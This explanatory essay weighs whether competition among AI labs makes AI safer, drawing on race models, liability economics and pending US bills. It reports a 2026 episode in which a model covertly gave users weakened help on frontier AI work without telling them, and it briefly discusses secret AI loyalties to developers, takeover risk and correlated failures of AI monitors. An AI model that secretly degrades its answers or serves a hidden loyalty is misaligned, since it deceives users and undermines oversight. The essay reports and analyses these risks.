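When capabilities are known, the number of teams affects the risk only by changing the leader's margin. With e = 1, a leader that is 0.5 ahead of four rivals runs a 50 per cent risk of disaster, while two teams only 0.1 apart run a 90 per cent risk. If the fifth-placed team left, the risk would not change. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge, but in their model the effect depends on which teams do. A merger between the leader and the runner-up would usually widen the lead, but a merger between the second and third teams could narrow it if their combined capability brought them closer to the leader.

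The argument for a safe lead is that a lab well ahead of its competitors can use some of its advantage to take more care. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI pledged to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) before OpenAI did. Keeping that pledge would remove one competitor and strengthen the leader.

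A company with a lead can take more care without falling behind, but it won't necessarily do so. The leader in the Armstrong model uses its whole lead for safety because a disaster would wipe out everything it stands to gain. A real company bears only part of the harm it causes, so it might use a comfortable lead to make more money instead.

A large lead can also make the laggard reckless. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models rival states, finds that a very hostile laggard with fairly strong capabilities may deploy a dangerous technology to gain an advantage. In that case, shared risk falls if the laggard catches up. The Armstrong model leaves out this risk because, in that model, only the winner's system can cause a disaster.

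### What newer models add

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, when a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, which raises the risk of catastrophe. Above a certain number of firms, each firm keeps racing even though it expects AGI to do it more harm than good. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

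Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, attaches numbers to a similar race. Labs choose how much of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. Slower progress gives safety research more time, so a month of delay lowers the danger, and Gan asks how large that reduction must be before a lab accepts the delay. For a lab racing against N − 1 others, the answer is

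N·r + κ(N − 1)π

The discount rate r is the value lost by waiting a month, 0.25 per cent. It is multiplied by N, the number of labs, because a lab that slows down alone removes only one Nth of the danger that all the labs would remove by slowing together. The second term is the lost chance of winning. It depends on how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds (κ, which is 0.075) and on the prize's share of everything the labs have at stake (π, which is one half with three labs). For three labs the terms are 0.75 and 7.5 per cent, so each refuses to wait unless a month of delay cuts the danger by about 8.3 per cent. Under a single rule for all three, a cut of 0.25 per cent would be enough to justify the delay.

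In this model, the probability of catastrophe is 53 per cent with two labs, 75 per cent with three and 81 per cent with four or five. Under the common rule it is 6 per cent. One cautious lab can't achieve much alone. If one of three labs slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two slow only part of the way and the risk is still 57 per cent.

Gan takes the 75 per cent assumption from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the starting figure is 25 per cent instead, the gap between racing and the common rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. The effect of extra labs on each lab's behaviour also depends on how Gan counts the danger. If every new lab adds a fixed amount of danger, the pressure to win is greatest with three labs, and each lab may race less hard when a fourth enters. Total risk still rises in Gan's calculations, which cover up to five labs,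 because there are more dangerous projects.

### Is there only one prize?

The race in Armstrong's model ends when one team wins, but a real lab that loses one round can lead the next. Askell and colleagues accept that the race may never end, but argue that labs would still hurry to stay ahead, particularly when the gaps between them are small.

How much labs hurry depends on how much they gain by being early. In Gan's baseline, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. If a head start matters half as much, perhaps because customers switch easily to a later model, the risk with three labs falls from 75 to 49 per cent. If it doesn't matter at all, the risk is 12 per cent. The lead changes hands often in today's market, which weakens the argument considerably unless labs expect some future lead to be permanent.

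A narrow gap between labs isn't dangerous in itself either. If every lab in Gan's model published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace set by the common rule. Gan treats this as an ideal case because real publication is late and incomplete. In the Armstrong model, by contrast, labs with no lead abandon safety entirely, because even a tiny cut in safety would win the race.

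*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that competition leads to premature releases when the first mover has an advantage, and that this race to the bottom becomes more likely as the firms' technologies become more alike. It also finds that when the first mover has no advantage, firms may wait too long so they can learn from their rivals' experiments.

Sharing the prize would make losing less painful. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends the Armstrong model to include a windfall clause, a promise to share extraordinary profits. If such a promise reduced e from 1 to 0.5 in a two-team race with m = 0.5 and known capabilities, the risk would fall from 83 to 67 per cent.

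### Would the danger itself deter them?

Labs in the Armstrong model also cannot react to one another. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can watch each other and change speed at any time. A disaster would end both firms' profits, and it becomes possible when the better model gets ahead of safety research. If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is high, the leader pauses until safety research or its rival catches up, much as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged labs to do in September 2026. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome is possible. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

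This somewhat supports the hope that fear of disaster will restrain the labs. But *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that a disaster that would hit every competitor equally does not affect any competitor's decision to go first.

A numerical example shows when that reply works. Suppose that winning is worth 1, losing 0.5 and a disaster 0, that two racing labs have equal chances of winning, and that the first powerful AI has a 40 per cent chance of causing a disaster. If its rival is racing, a lab can expect 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 by staying out and 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45 by joining. Both values are multiplied by the same chance of avoiding disaster, so joining is better unless disaster is certain.

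Now suppose that the loser also finishes its AI, which carries a separate 40 per cent risk. Joining is then worth 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.27, and the lab does better to stay out. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, makes this kind of objection, arguing that under some assumptions about the danger, the only stable outcome is for both sides to pause. With the payoffs above, however, a lab that puts the risk from each AI below one in three will still race.

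Developers that do race can also become less careful when there is a second dangerous system. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that when the loser's tests can cause a disaster too, each side gains less from its own precautions, because the other side's carelessness can still cause one. If the two sides contribute equally to the danger, consider losing as bad as a disaster and don't know their own capabilities, their level of care can fall by half.

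### Does safety always cost speed?

In the Armstrong model, each unit of safety reduces progress by one unit. Readers objected in *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the paper, that a system needs some safety to work at all. Some safety work, such as training on people's ratings, also makes an AI model easier to sell.

This objection limits the argument but doesn't refute it. Askell and colleagues assume only that, at some point, another dollar spent on safety speeds a lab up less than a dollar spent elsewhere. Labs will still make the fixes that improve their products, but they will be tempted to cut work such as searching for a rare failure that no customer has noticed.

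Cheaper or better safety research would reduce the danger, but labs may use some of the gain to go faster. In Gan's model, racing labs speed up when safety research becomes more productive, which cancels 26 to 34 per cent of the reduction in risk. Requiring labs to spend 25 per cent of their computing power on safety, instead of 5 per cent, lowers the risk from 75 to 54 per cent, even though they also devote a larger share to capability research.

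### Where are the buyers and regulators?

The Armstrong model leaves out customers, courts and regulators, which may be its biggest omission. Drug companies also profit from reaching the market early, yet they don't generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulation, liability and buyers make drug companies pay more of the cost of unsafe products. They expect the same pressures to affect AI companies, but less strongly, because AI's risks are harder to measure and there are fewer rules.

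Buyers do most to prevent harms that they can see and that fall on them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) predicts that fierce competition will encourage considerable spending to prevent many kinds of accident, but argues that frontier labs neglect the research needed to prevent rare catastrophes.

Liability has a similar limit, because a company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a lab worth $500 billion faces a 1 per cent chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the lab's expected loss is at most $5 billion, even if the courts work perfectly, so it would refuse to spend $10 billion to remove the risk. Competition weakens the incentive further if the work would also delay a release.

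## The case that competition makes AI safer

A developer that cuts corners to win a race may lose customers as a result. Supporters of competition expect buyers to avoid careless developers and rival labs to find one another's mistakes. They also worry that, without competition, no outsider could check a dominant developer.

### Buyers who pay for accidents

Tsoy presents a mathematical model of one AI provider and m competing firms that pay for access. The introductory example is several travel agencies that use the same AI to answer customers' questions. If an agency's chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency may lose business or pay a fine, so it has a reason to want a safer product.

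The provider first decides how much safety training to give the AI. Each firm then negotiates an access fee with the provider, decides how much safety training to add for its own purposes, and finally decides how much to sell. The provider and the firms all maximise profit and anticipate the later steps.

Using the AI makes a firm's work cheaper but causes accidents, which more safety data can prevent. Tsoy sets the firm's cost for each unit it sells at

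a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β

where k is the firm's own safety data and n is the provider's. The exponent ρ is below 1 because the provider's general data suit the firm's task less well than the firm's own. The learning exponent β sets how fast accidents fall as data accumulate. If β = 1, doubling the total in brackets halves the second term, which is the cost of avoidable accidents. The first term, a, covers production and any accidents that no training can prevent.

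The firm keeps adding data until the next batch would cost more than it saves. That happens when the total in brackets reaches

(βbA/λ)^(1/(1 + β))

where λ is the price of a unit of data and A is the rate at which the firm loses profit as its unit cost rises. With β = 1, this target is simply the square root of bA/λ.

Competing firms aim for more safety data than they would if they maximised their joint profit. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from its rivals, which firms maximising their joint profit would have no reason to do. Suppose the firms sell close substitutes, with a substitutability of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. With one rival, 40 per cent of what a firm gains by cutting its accident costs comes out of the rival's profit, and with four rivals, 73 per cent does. Each of two competing firms aims for about 1.3 times the joint-profit level of safety data,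 and each of five aims for about 1.9 times.

Yet each firm invests about 20 per cent less when five compete than when two do. With more competitors, each firm has fewer sales and smaller profits, so it gains less by making each sale safer. The ratio rises from 1.3 to 1.9 only because the joint-profit level falls even faster. The table sets each firm's target at 100 when two firms compete.

| Safety data per firm | Two firms | Five firms |
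|---|---|---|
| What a competing firm aims for | 100 | 80 |
| What would maximise joint profit | 77 | 42 |
| What would maximise profit plus consumers' gains | 107 | 73 |

By the standard in the last row, two firms invest slightly too little and five slightly too much. But that standard includes only what consumers gain from buying the products and leaves out any accident harm that the firms don't pay for.

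The provider is well placed to do more, since one round of its training helps every firm. But it must pay for the training before it negotiates fees, and then it collects only part of what the firms save. Suppose it charges a flat fee and bargaining gives it half of the gain. If ρ = 0.5 and the firms still do some training of their own, it would gather only about a quarter of the data that would maximise joint profit. The firms would all benefit from paying it to do more, but each negotiates with it separately.

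This shortfall may raise costs without making products less safe, because when the provider does less, the firms add more data until they reach their own target. Products are less safe if a fully rewarded provider would have exceeded that target, which is most likely when the provider serves many firms.

Tsoy's result concerns competition among a provider's customers, while the dispute over frontier labs concerns competition among providers. Tsoy sketches an extension with several providers and customers who find it hard to switch, in which fees fall but safety investment stays the same. So the model gives little support to the idea that a fourth or fifth frontier lab would make AI safer. Firms that turn to an open-weight model generally end up with less safety training, because no provider adds to it for them.

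Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risks, and the main model counts an accident only to the extent that the firm pays for it. This leaves out most of what worries people who fear a race to the bottom. Tsoy's model has no race either, because no firm gains by releasing first and safety training costs money but takes no time. Even if buyers insist on a safer chatbot, firms still compete for the lead, and that competition causes most of the danger in Gan's model.

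Buyers might still have some influence over the labs themselves. Frazier (2026), in *The AI Frontier Must be Fiercely Competitive*, argues that a company choosing between two equally capable models will prefer the safer one if it knows the risks and the market offers a real range of safety, capability and price. Frazier thought in January 2026 that the market was far from offering that range, with OpenAI holding about 60 per cent of consumer AI services. Customers may also care more about price or capability than about safety. Frazier concedes that having many frontier labs may make the worst outcomes more likely, including loss of control and theft of model weights.

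### Several labs, several approaches

Nobody yet knows which safety methods will work on much more capable systems. If several labs try different methods, they are less likely to all make the same mistake. Rivals also have a commercial reason to look for faults in each other's systems. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, suggests that competing labs may do this and may publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals.

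In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of joint tests of their public models. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 behaved most robustly, while three other OpenAI models were more willing to help with misuse. No model seemed seriously misaligned. A customer would struggle to run such tests as well as a lab that builds similar systems. But the two companies arranged the tests together, so the results support having capable rivals that sometimes cooperate, and are only weak evidence that rivalry itself makes AI safer.

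Competition also gives staff some influence over safety. Researchers who think their employer is careless can move to a competitor without giving up frontier work, and because such researchers are scarce, a lab has some reason to keep them content. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, partly because they disagreed with OpenAI about safety. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling superhuman AI, resigned in May 2024, complaining that the company had put products ahead of safety, and joined Anthropic the same month.

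Researchers still have few employers to choose from. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, complains that they must choose between independence and relevance, because only a few private labs have the computing power for frontier work. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026), Konwinski describes safety as error correction, and points out that medicine and aviation improved because talented people could openly challenge accepted practice. The essay proposes a research commons that would give scientists outside the big labs access to leading models and large amounts of computing power. Konwinski doesn't expect the commons to match the labs' budgets, but hopes that limited resources will push its researchers toward methods the labs have overlooked.

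Most of the benefit of outside scrutiny may come from the first few rivals. If each independently has a 50 per cent chance of finding a given fault, the chance that at least one finds it is 75 per cent with two rivals and 94 per cent with four. The second rival adds 25 percentage points, while the fourth adds only 6.

Even these figures depend on the rivals' blind spots being unrelated. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reviews evidence that models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than they would by chance, so the number of providers can overstate how varied their models are. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that this overlap in errors is greater among larger models, which is discouraging if the largest models most need checking.

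The overlap matters when labs use one AI model to watch another. Suppose two monitors each miss 10 per cent of dangerous actions. If their failures are independent, both miss the same action only 1 per cent of the time. If the second misses half of whatever the first one misses, that rises to 5 per cent, and adding a monitor from another company helps much less. Labs' testing methods and internal rules could still differ more than their models' answers do, but these studies don't measure that.

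Variety has a more serious drawback if the outcome depends on the worst lab. Different approaches help when labs can compare results and copy the best, but a catastrophe might leave no time for that. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that developers willing to abandon safety may be the first to reach superintelligence.

Suppose five labs each build a dangerous system. Four run a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe, and the fifth, which is careless, runs a 30 per cent risk. The chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is 35 per cent. If a government allowed only one lab, picked at random, to go ahead, the average risk would be 7.6 per cent. For five labs to match that figure, competition would have to cut the risk at each to about 1.6 per cent. However, a lab without rivals might become more careless, and the case for competition depends heavily on how much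 more careless it would be.

The same difficulty arises when dissenting staff leave to start their own lab. The OpenAI critics who left to found Anthropic created a lab with different views on safety, but also another competitor at the frontier.

### A developer that nobody can check

A dominant AI developer could be dangerous even if its products never malfunctioned. Outsiders would have no comparable system to test its statements against, and few people elsewhere would have the skill to notice wrongdoing. Forethought is particularly concerned about secret loyalties, where an AI system is secretly inclined to serve its developer or a small group. A leader who wanted to seize power could use such a system, and could hide it more easily if no independent lab had the expertise to expose it.

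Competition also spreads access. A lab with rivals has to sell something close to its best model or lose customers, while a lone developer could keep its best for itself. Forethought thinks this would leave everyone else much weaker, because they would lack equally powerful tools. But people who fear a race to the bottom blame hasty releases on this same pressure to sell early. Hurried executives also have a better excuse for skipping the internal checks that might reveal a model's secret loyalty.

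Frazier cites the American telegraph as evidence that a dominant firm serves the public badly. In the 1880s Western Union dominated the market and charged 38 cents for ten words, while twenty words cost 25 cents in England. Frazier credits Europe's more competitive market, but the British Post Office had run inland telegraphs as a state monopoly since 1870, so the comparison doesn't show that competition lowered prices.

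### Anthropic's limits on rival developers

This worry about power became practical in a dispute in June 2026. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, then the strongest model available to the public. Its system card, a 319-page document on the model's abilities and safeguards, disclosed that Fable would, without telling the user, give weakened help with requests about building frontier language models. Such requests might concern training infrastructure for large models or AI chip design.

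Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the original passage in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic planned to weaken the answers by methods such as changing the user's prompt or adjusting the model's internal workings. It expected this to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations.

Many researchers objected within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought the policy supported the view that "AI safety has been hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". Jeremy Howard, who runs the research group Fast AI, argued that Anthropic was still using its best model for its own frontier research, so the policy would widen the imbalance of power without stopping frontier progress. Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*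 reports that Ball later joined OpenAI, one of Anthropic's main competitors, to build a policy team.

Konwinski argued that Anthropic's main error was to assume that the decision was its to make, an objection that openness alone would not answer. A company that controls access to the frontier can start to see itself as the technology's governor, but its leaders' good intentions do not amount to a system of government.

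Anthropic defended the restriction but not the secrecy. In its revised *System Card* (2026), the company says it worries about speeding up other developers who may build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards, though it is unsure how severe this danger is. Its terms of service already barred customers from using Claude to develop competing models, and the technical restriction was meant for those most willing to ignore the terms.

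Anthropic explained the secrecy in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces. Users can probe a visible safeguard to find its limits, so making it robust takes time. An invisible one can be narrower, which let Anthropic release the model sooner and interfere with fewer innocent requests. The company called this the wrong trade-off and apologised. Within two days it changed the policy, though it kept the restriction on helping rivals. Its apps now openly send flagged requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, and developers who connect their own software to Fable receive a refusal with a reason.

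Outsiders cannot easily tell whether such a rule is meant to protect the public or Anthropic's business, because either motive would produce it. Mowshowitz suspects some of both and considers both legitimate, but thinks the secrecy was a serious mistake because it gave every user a reason to distrust odd answers. People who fear a race to the bottom have a further reason to accept the restriction, because if Anthropic is more careful than its rivals, slowing them down widens the more careful company's lead. That defence depends on Anthropic's own judgement of who is careful, and Konwinski objects to relying on that judgement.

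The reversal is modest evidence for competition. Anthropic had published the policy, and people angered by it could take their work to OpenAI or Google. A developer without rivals would probably have felt less need to apologise. Restrictions may also encourage new competitors. *Open platforms beat power plays*, a letter published by the education company DeepLearning.AI that June, noted that the US government had also restricted access to frontier models within the same two weeks, and that businesses and countries were now trying harder to obtain AI that nobody could cut off.

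### Should there be one Western AGI project?

Some people who worry about racing would go much further than restricting rivals. They would merge Western work on AGI into a single project or close every project but the leading one. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) considers a single project under direct US government control. The government could in effect prevent anyone else from training a frontier model by taking up most of the necessary computing power, without having to nationalise any company.

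A single project would have no domestic competitor to beat, could spend more on security, and would have fewer systems to protect. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) makes a similar case for a global project, which could set the balance between development and safety research for all of today's rival developers. It acknowledges that this would take perhaps unprecedented cooperation between governments, and that a successful project could become more powerful than any of its member countries.

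Forethought doubts that merging Western projects would end the most important race, the one with China. Combining the West's computing power might increase America's lead and leave more time for a pause. But China might respond by combining its own projects, and a government that had created the project to beat China would find it politically hard to pause. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) also says that other countries might race in response to a national project and neglect safety and security.

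The effect on security is uncertain for a similar reason. The weights of a single well-guarded project would be harder to steal, but they would also be more valuable and might attract earlier and more determined attacks. A very large project would also have more staff and buildings to protect. Forethought thinks the US government could instead help several companies secure their systems, or require them to.

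Careful design could limit the project's power. Forethought suggests that the project might do only the initial training and safety testing, then give several private companies access to models close to its best. Those companies would adapt the models and compete to sell them. But the project would keep to this arrangement only as long as official policy required it, whereas a company with rivals has to keep selling to survive. Once the project became extremely powerful, it might ignore the limits.

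Forethought's best guess is that centralising would be "probably net bad" because it would concentrate power, though it stresses how uncertain this is. The judgement depends partly on how likely one thinks AI is to escape human control. Forethought puts the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 per cent, and acknowledges that many others put it higher.

Suppose a single project would cut the chance of an AI takeover by a fifth but add 3 percentage points to the chance of a permanent dictatorship, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. If the takeover risk starts at 10 per cent, the project lowers it by 2 points, which is less than the 3 points of dictatorship risk it adds, so it does net harm. If the takeover risk starts at 40 per cent, the project lowers it by 8 points and is well worth having. The two sides could therefore agree about the project's effects and still disagree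 about whether to build it, because they start from different estimates of takeover risk.

Forethought recommends working on good versions of both a single AI project and multiple projects, instead of pushing for either. It expects the difference between a well-governed single project and a badly governed one to be larger than the difference between single and multiple projects generally.

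## The case that rules matter more than the number of firms

Some people apply Forethought's point about governance to the whole AI market. Neither monopoly nor competition gives a developer a financial reason to prevent harm it doesn't pay for. On this view, safety therefore depends mainly on rules that make developers pay for harm to outsiders or require them to prevent it.

### A safeguard that nobody builds

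Take a safeguard that costs $10 million and cuts expected harm to third parties by $50 million. The developer would be liable for only a tenth of that harm, so it would spend $10 million to save $5 million. As with the month of testing in the first section, a monopolist and a lab with several rivals face the same sum, and neither builds the safeguard. A developer that cares only about profit builds it if

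liability share × harm prevented > cost

Here the share has to be above 20 per cent, and at that point both the monopolist and the competitor build the safeguard.

The share that matters is the one developers expect to pay in practice. If the law made them pay for all the harm but victims could prove only a tenth of it in court, the share would still be 10 per cent.

Competition can raise the share of the harm a developer must be liable for before a safeguard is worth its cost to the developer. If the safeguard delays a release and rivals take $15 million of sales, its cost to the developer is $25 million and the share has to be above 50 per cent. If the delay costs more than $40 million, even full liability isn't enough. The number of firms therefore still matters, but a rule that makes every lab wait removes much of this extra cost.

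Bengio and colleagues also treat harm to outsiders and competitive pressure as separate problems. Companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is diffuse or delayed. Liability law is uncertain partly because developers keep much of their risk management private, which makes it hard to link an injury to a design choice. AI agents that act with little human oversight add to the uncertainty. Bengio and colleagues recommend no particular policy, but warn that early rules may entrench measures that don't work and that waiting for better evidence leaves people exposed.

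### Liability, standards, licences and audits

Liability lets the developer, which usually knows its own model best, choose which precautions to take. But liability works poorly when nobody can trace the harm or when the harm costs more than the company owns.

A minimum standard can cover harm that no victim could trace to its source, provided the regulator knows what to require. The penalty also has to be large enough to deter violations. In the example, the developer gains $5 million by skipping the safeguard, so if inspectors catch one violation in four, the fine has to exceed $20 million.

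Audits do little by themselves, but they make other rules harder to evade. If an audit raised the chance of detection to one in two, a fine of just over $10 million would be enough.

Under licensing, a lab can't release a model until a regulator approves it. A lab that expects to earn $100 million a month from a new model will quickly spend $10 million on a safeguard if it can't sell the model without one. Carelessness then delays a release instead of speeding it up, which reverses the usual incentive in a race. But a slow regulator would also delay careful labs, and a weak one would approve models it hadn't properly examined. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that one proposed testing requirement would bind only as far as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, had the staff and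 tools to keep up. It also argues that a developer's other duties would depend on liability for severe harm to have consequences.

### Three bills before Congress

American states have mostly chosen to require disclosure. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The Carnegie Endowment (2025) links this emphasis partly to the controversy over SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Later state bills relied more on transparency and less on liability. Disclosure may help victims prove a claim but otherwise does little to change the sum in the example.

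Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other groups urged the Senate in September to let the government set binding standards. They argued that voluntary commitments go only as far as the companies allow. Two weeks later, the White House announced a voluntary accord with leading companies.

In early December, Congress was considering three main proposals, and none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

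Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. It relies on independent organisations to assess models and sets no binding federal safety standards, so a developer could still decide against the safeguard. The developer's main financial risk would be a blocking order. If leaving out the safeguard raised the chance of an order by 3 percentage points, and an order would cost $200 million in sales, the developer's expected losses would rise by $6 million. Added to its $5 million of liability, that would be just enough to justify building the safeguard. A rise of 2 points would not be enough. An earlier version of the bill backed its emergency orders with fines of up to $10 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), but the government had to justify an order if the developer asked for a hearing.

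Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model. If approval depended on the safeguard, the developer would weigh the safeguard's $10 million cost against everything the model could earn, and its share of liability would hardly matter. Hashim and colleagues say the bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, calls the administration's steps since April de facto licensing, although an executive order in June stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing.

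Under the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. If that liability covered all the harm in the example, the safeguard would save its developer $50 million. The liability clause seems best suited to cases such as an AI agent breaking into another company's network unprompted. It might not cover a break-in that a user had requested, so the standards would have to address misuse.

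The draft would also let CAISI require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. Such limits could reduce what a careful lab loses by waiting, because its rivals would have to slow down too. However, most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months. The sponsors were still asking for comments on the text when they published *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

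Congress could also reduce developers' liability. In 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed the RISE Act, which would shield AI developers from some liability if they disclosed how they trained their models (VentureBeat, *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data*, 2025). If the shield covered the harm in the example, the developer's $5 million incentive to build the safeguard would fall to zero.

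### When a weak standard backfires

A weak safety standard can make AI less safe if it applies only to the firms that adapt a model. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a developer that brings an AI to some level of safety and an application firm that can then raise it further. Safer products earn more revenue, which the two firms divide in proportions they agree on beforehand. In the simplest version, revenue equals the final level of safety, and each firm's cost is the square of the amount of safety it adds.

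If the firms split the revenue equally and face no rules, each adds 0.25, so the product's safety is 0.50. Each firm receives 0.25, pays 0.0625 and keeps 0.1875.

Now the regulator requires the application firm to reach a safety level of at least 0.49. The developer can stop spending on safety, because the application firm will meet the standard alone rather than leave the market. The product's safety falls to 0.49. The developer's profit rises to 0.245, while the application firm's falls to about 0.005. Without the standard, the developer would have lost profit by stopping its safety spending, because the application firm would still have added only 0.25.

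The loss of safety in this case is tiny. With the same equal split, any standard between 0.375 and 0.50 lowers safety, but one just above 0.375 lowers it by nearly a quarter.

Standards for both firms can avoid the problem. If the developer has to reach 0.5 and the application firm 1, safety doubles and each firm's profit rises by a third, to 0.25. Each firm would agree to do more if it were sure the other would too, and the law provides that assurance. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be why some companies ask for regulation.

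Tsoy finds no such backfiring, and attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues using quadratic costs and not directly modelling competition and bargaining. But Laufer and colleagues' model does include bargaining over revenue, so that can't be the whole explanation. A more important difference is how application firms respond when the developer does less. Without a standard, Laufer's application firm adds the same amount of safety however much the developer provides. Tsoy's firms add whatever is needed to reach their own target. If that target is 100 units, a standard of 90 changes nothing, and a standard of 120 raises the total.

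A developer's incentive to spare the application firm work also depends on when the two agree on payment. In Laufer's model, the developer has already agreed its share of the revenue before training, so it gets nothing extra for sparing the firm work, while in Tsoy's the provider negotiates its fees after training and recovers part of the saving.

Tsoy's result does not support strict standards in every case. Strict standards reduce profits and could lead firms to give up the AI or the provider to leave the market. Tsoy's model also assumes perfect enforcement. The three bills in Congress focus on frontier developers, so they largely avoid the arrangement that backfires in Laufer's model.

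### Who can afford to comply

Compliance has fixed costs, which favour large firms. If audits, specialists and paperwork cost $20 million a year, they take 0.1 per cent of revenue at a company with sales of $20 billion and 20 per cent at one with sales of $100 million. Anyone who expects competition to improve safety has reason to worry about rules that drive out smaller rivals.

Something like this happened after the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), found that websites soon cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15 per cent, and that concentration among those suppliers rose by 17 per cent.

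Legislators can exempt small developers or give them lighter duties. A draft federal bill of June 2026 applied only to frontier developers with revenue above $50 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The larger companies in that group would have had to publish safety frameworks and undergo audits twice a year. The smaller ones would mainly have had to publish a report with each release and disclose serious safety incidents within 15 days, according to *The Best AI Bill Congress Hasn't Introduced Yet*, a post on LessWrong. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of that draft, also varied its requirements by developer size when introduced in July.

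Revenue is an imperfect test of size. The LessWrong post points out that a revenue threshold would exempt Safe Superintelligence, the lab run by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, which had a great deal of money but no revenue. A threshold based on the computing power used in training could cover such a lab. But Bengio and colleagues note that developers can now also improve a model by using more computing power when it runs, which a training threshold misses.

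The objection about compliance costs is fairly weak at the frontier. An extra $20 million is small next to the cost of training a leading model, so it would rarely decide who enters. The objection is much stronger against rules that also cover the thousands of firms building applications.

### Who writes the rules

Concentration can also weaken the rules themselves. Large companies may shape rules to suit their own interests, which economists call regulatory capture. Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that small groups organise more easily around a shared interest. If a rule would cost an industry $1 billion, each of five equal firms would save $200 million by defeating it, so any one of them would pay for a $20 million campaign. Each of a hundred equal firms would save only $10 million, so none would pay for the campaign alone.

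AI companies have increased their lobbying. OpenAI disclosed to Congress that it spent $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023, and Anthropic's reported spending rose from $280,000 to $720,000. Meta reported about $24 million in 2024, but that total covers all its lobbying, not only on AI. These figures don't measure what the lobbying achieved.

Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Fifteen described companies influencing policy by setting the agenda, and 13 mentioned advocacy such as lobbying. The experts worried mainly that regulatory capture would lead to weak rules, no rules or rules with the wrong priorities. The interviews are evidence of what informed people fear, but they don't measure how often companies succeed.

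Companies can also try to shift safety duties onto others. In 2022 OpenAI told the European Commission that its language model GPT-3 was not a high-risk system in itself, although customers could put it to high-risk uses. This argument is reasonable, since risk often depends on use. But if it left application firms with all the safety duties, it would create the arrangement in which weak rules backfire.

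A company may also welcome strict rules that keep out competitors. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI openly supported licensing for powerful models in 2023. A company seeking protection from new rivals would do that, but so would one that fears a race and wants everyone under the same rules.

Some rules are harder for the industry to capture than others. An agency that writes technical standards depends on the industry for much of its information, whereas courts decide liability claims one by one and hear from the victims. Companies can still lobby legislators for a liability shield like the one in the RISE Act. Federal rules that let states go further are also harder to capture, because a company that weakens the national standard then has to win the same argument in each state.

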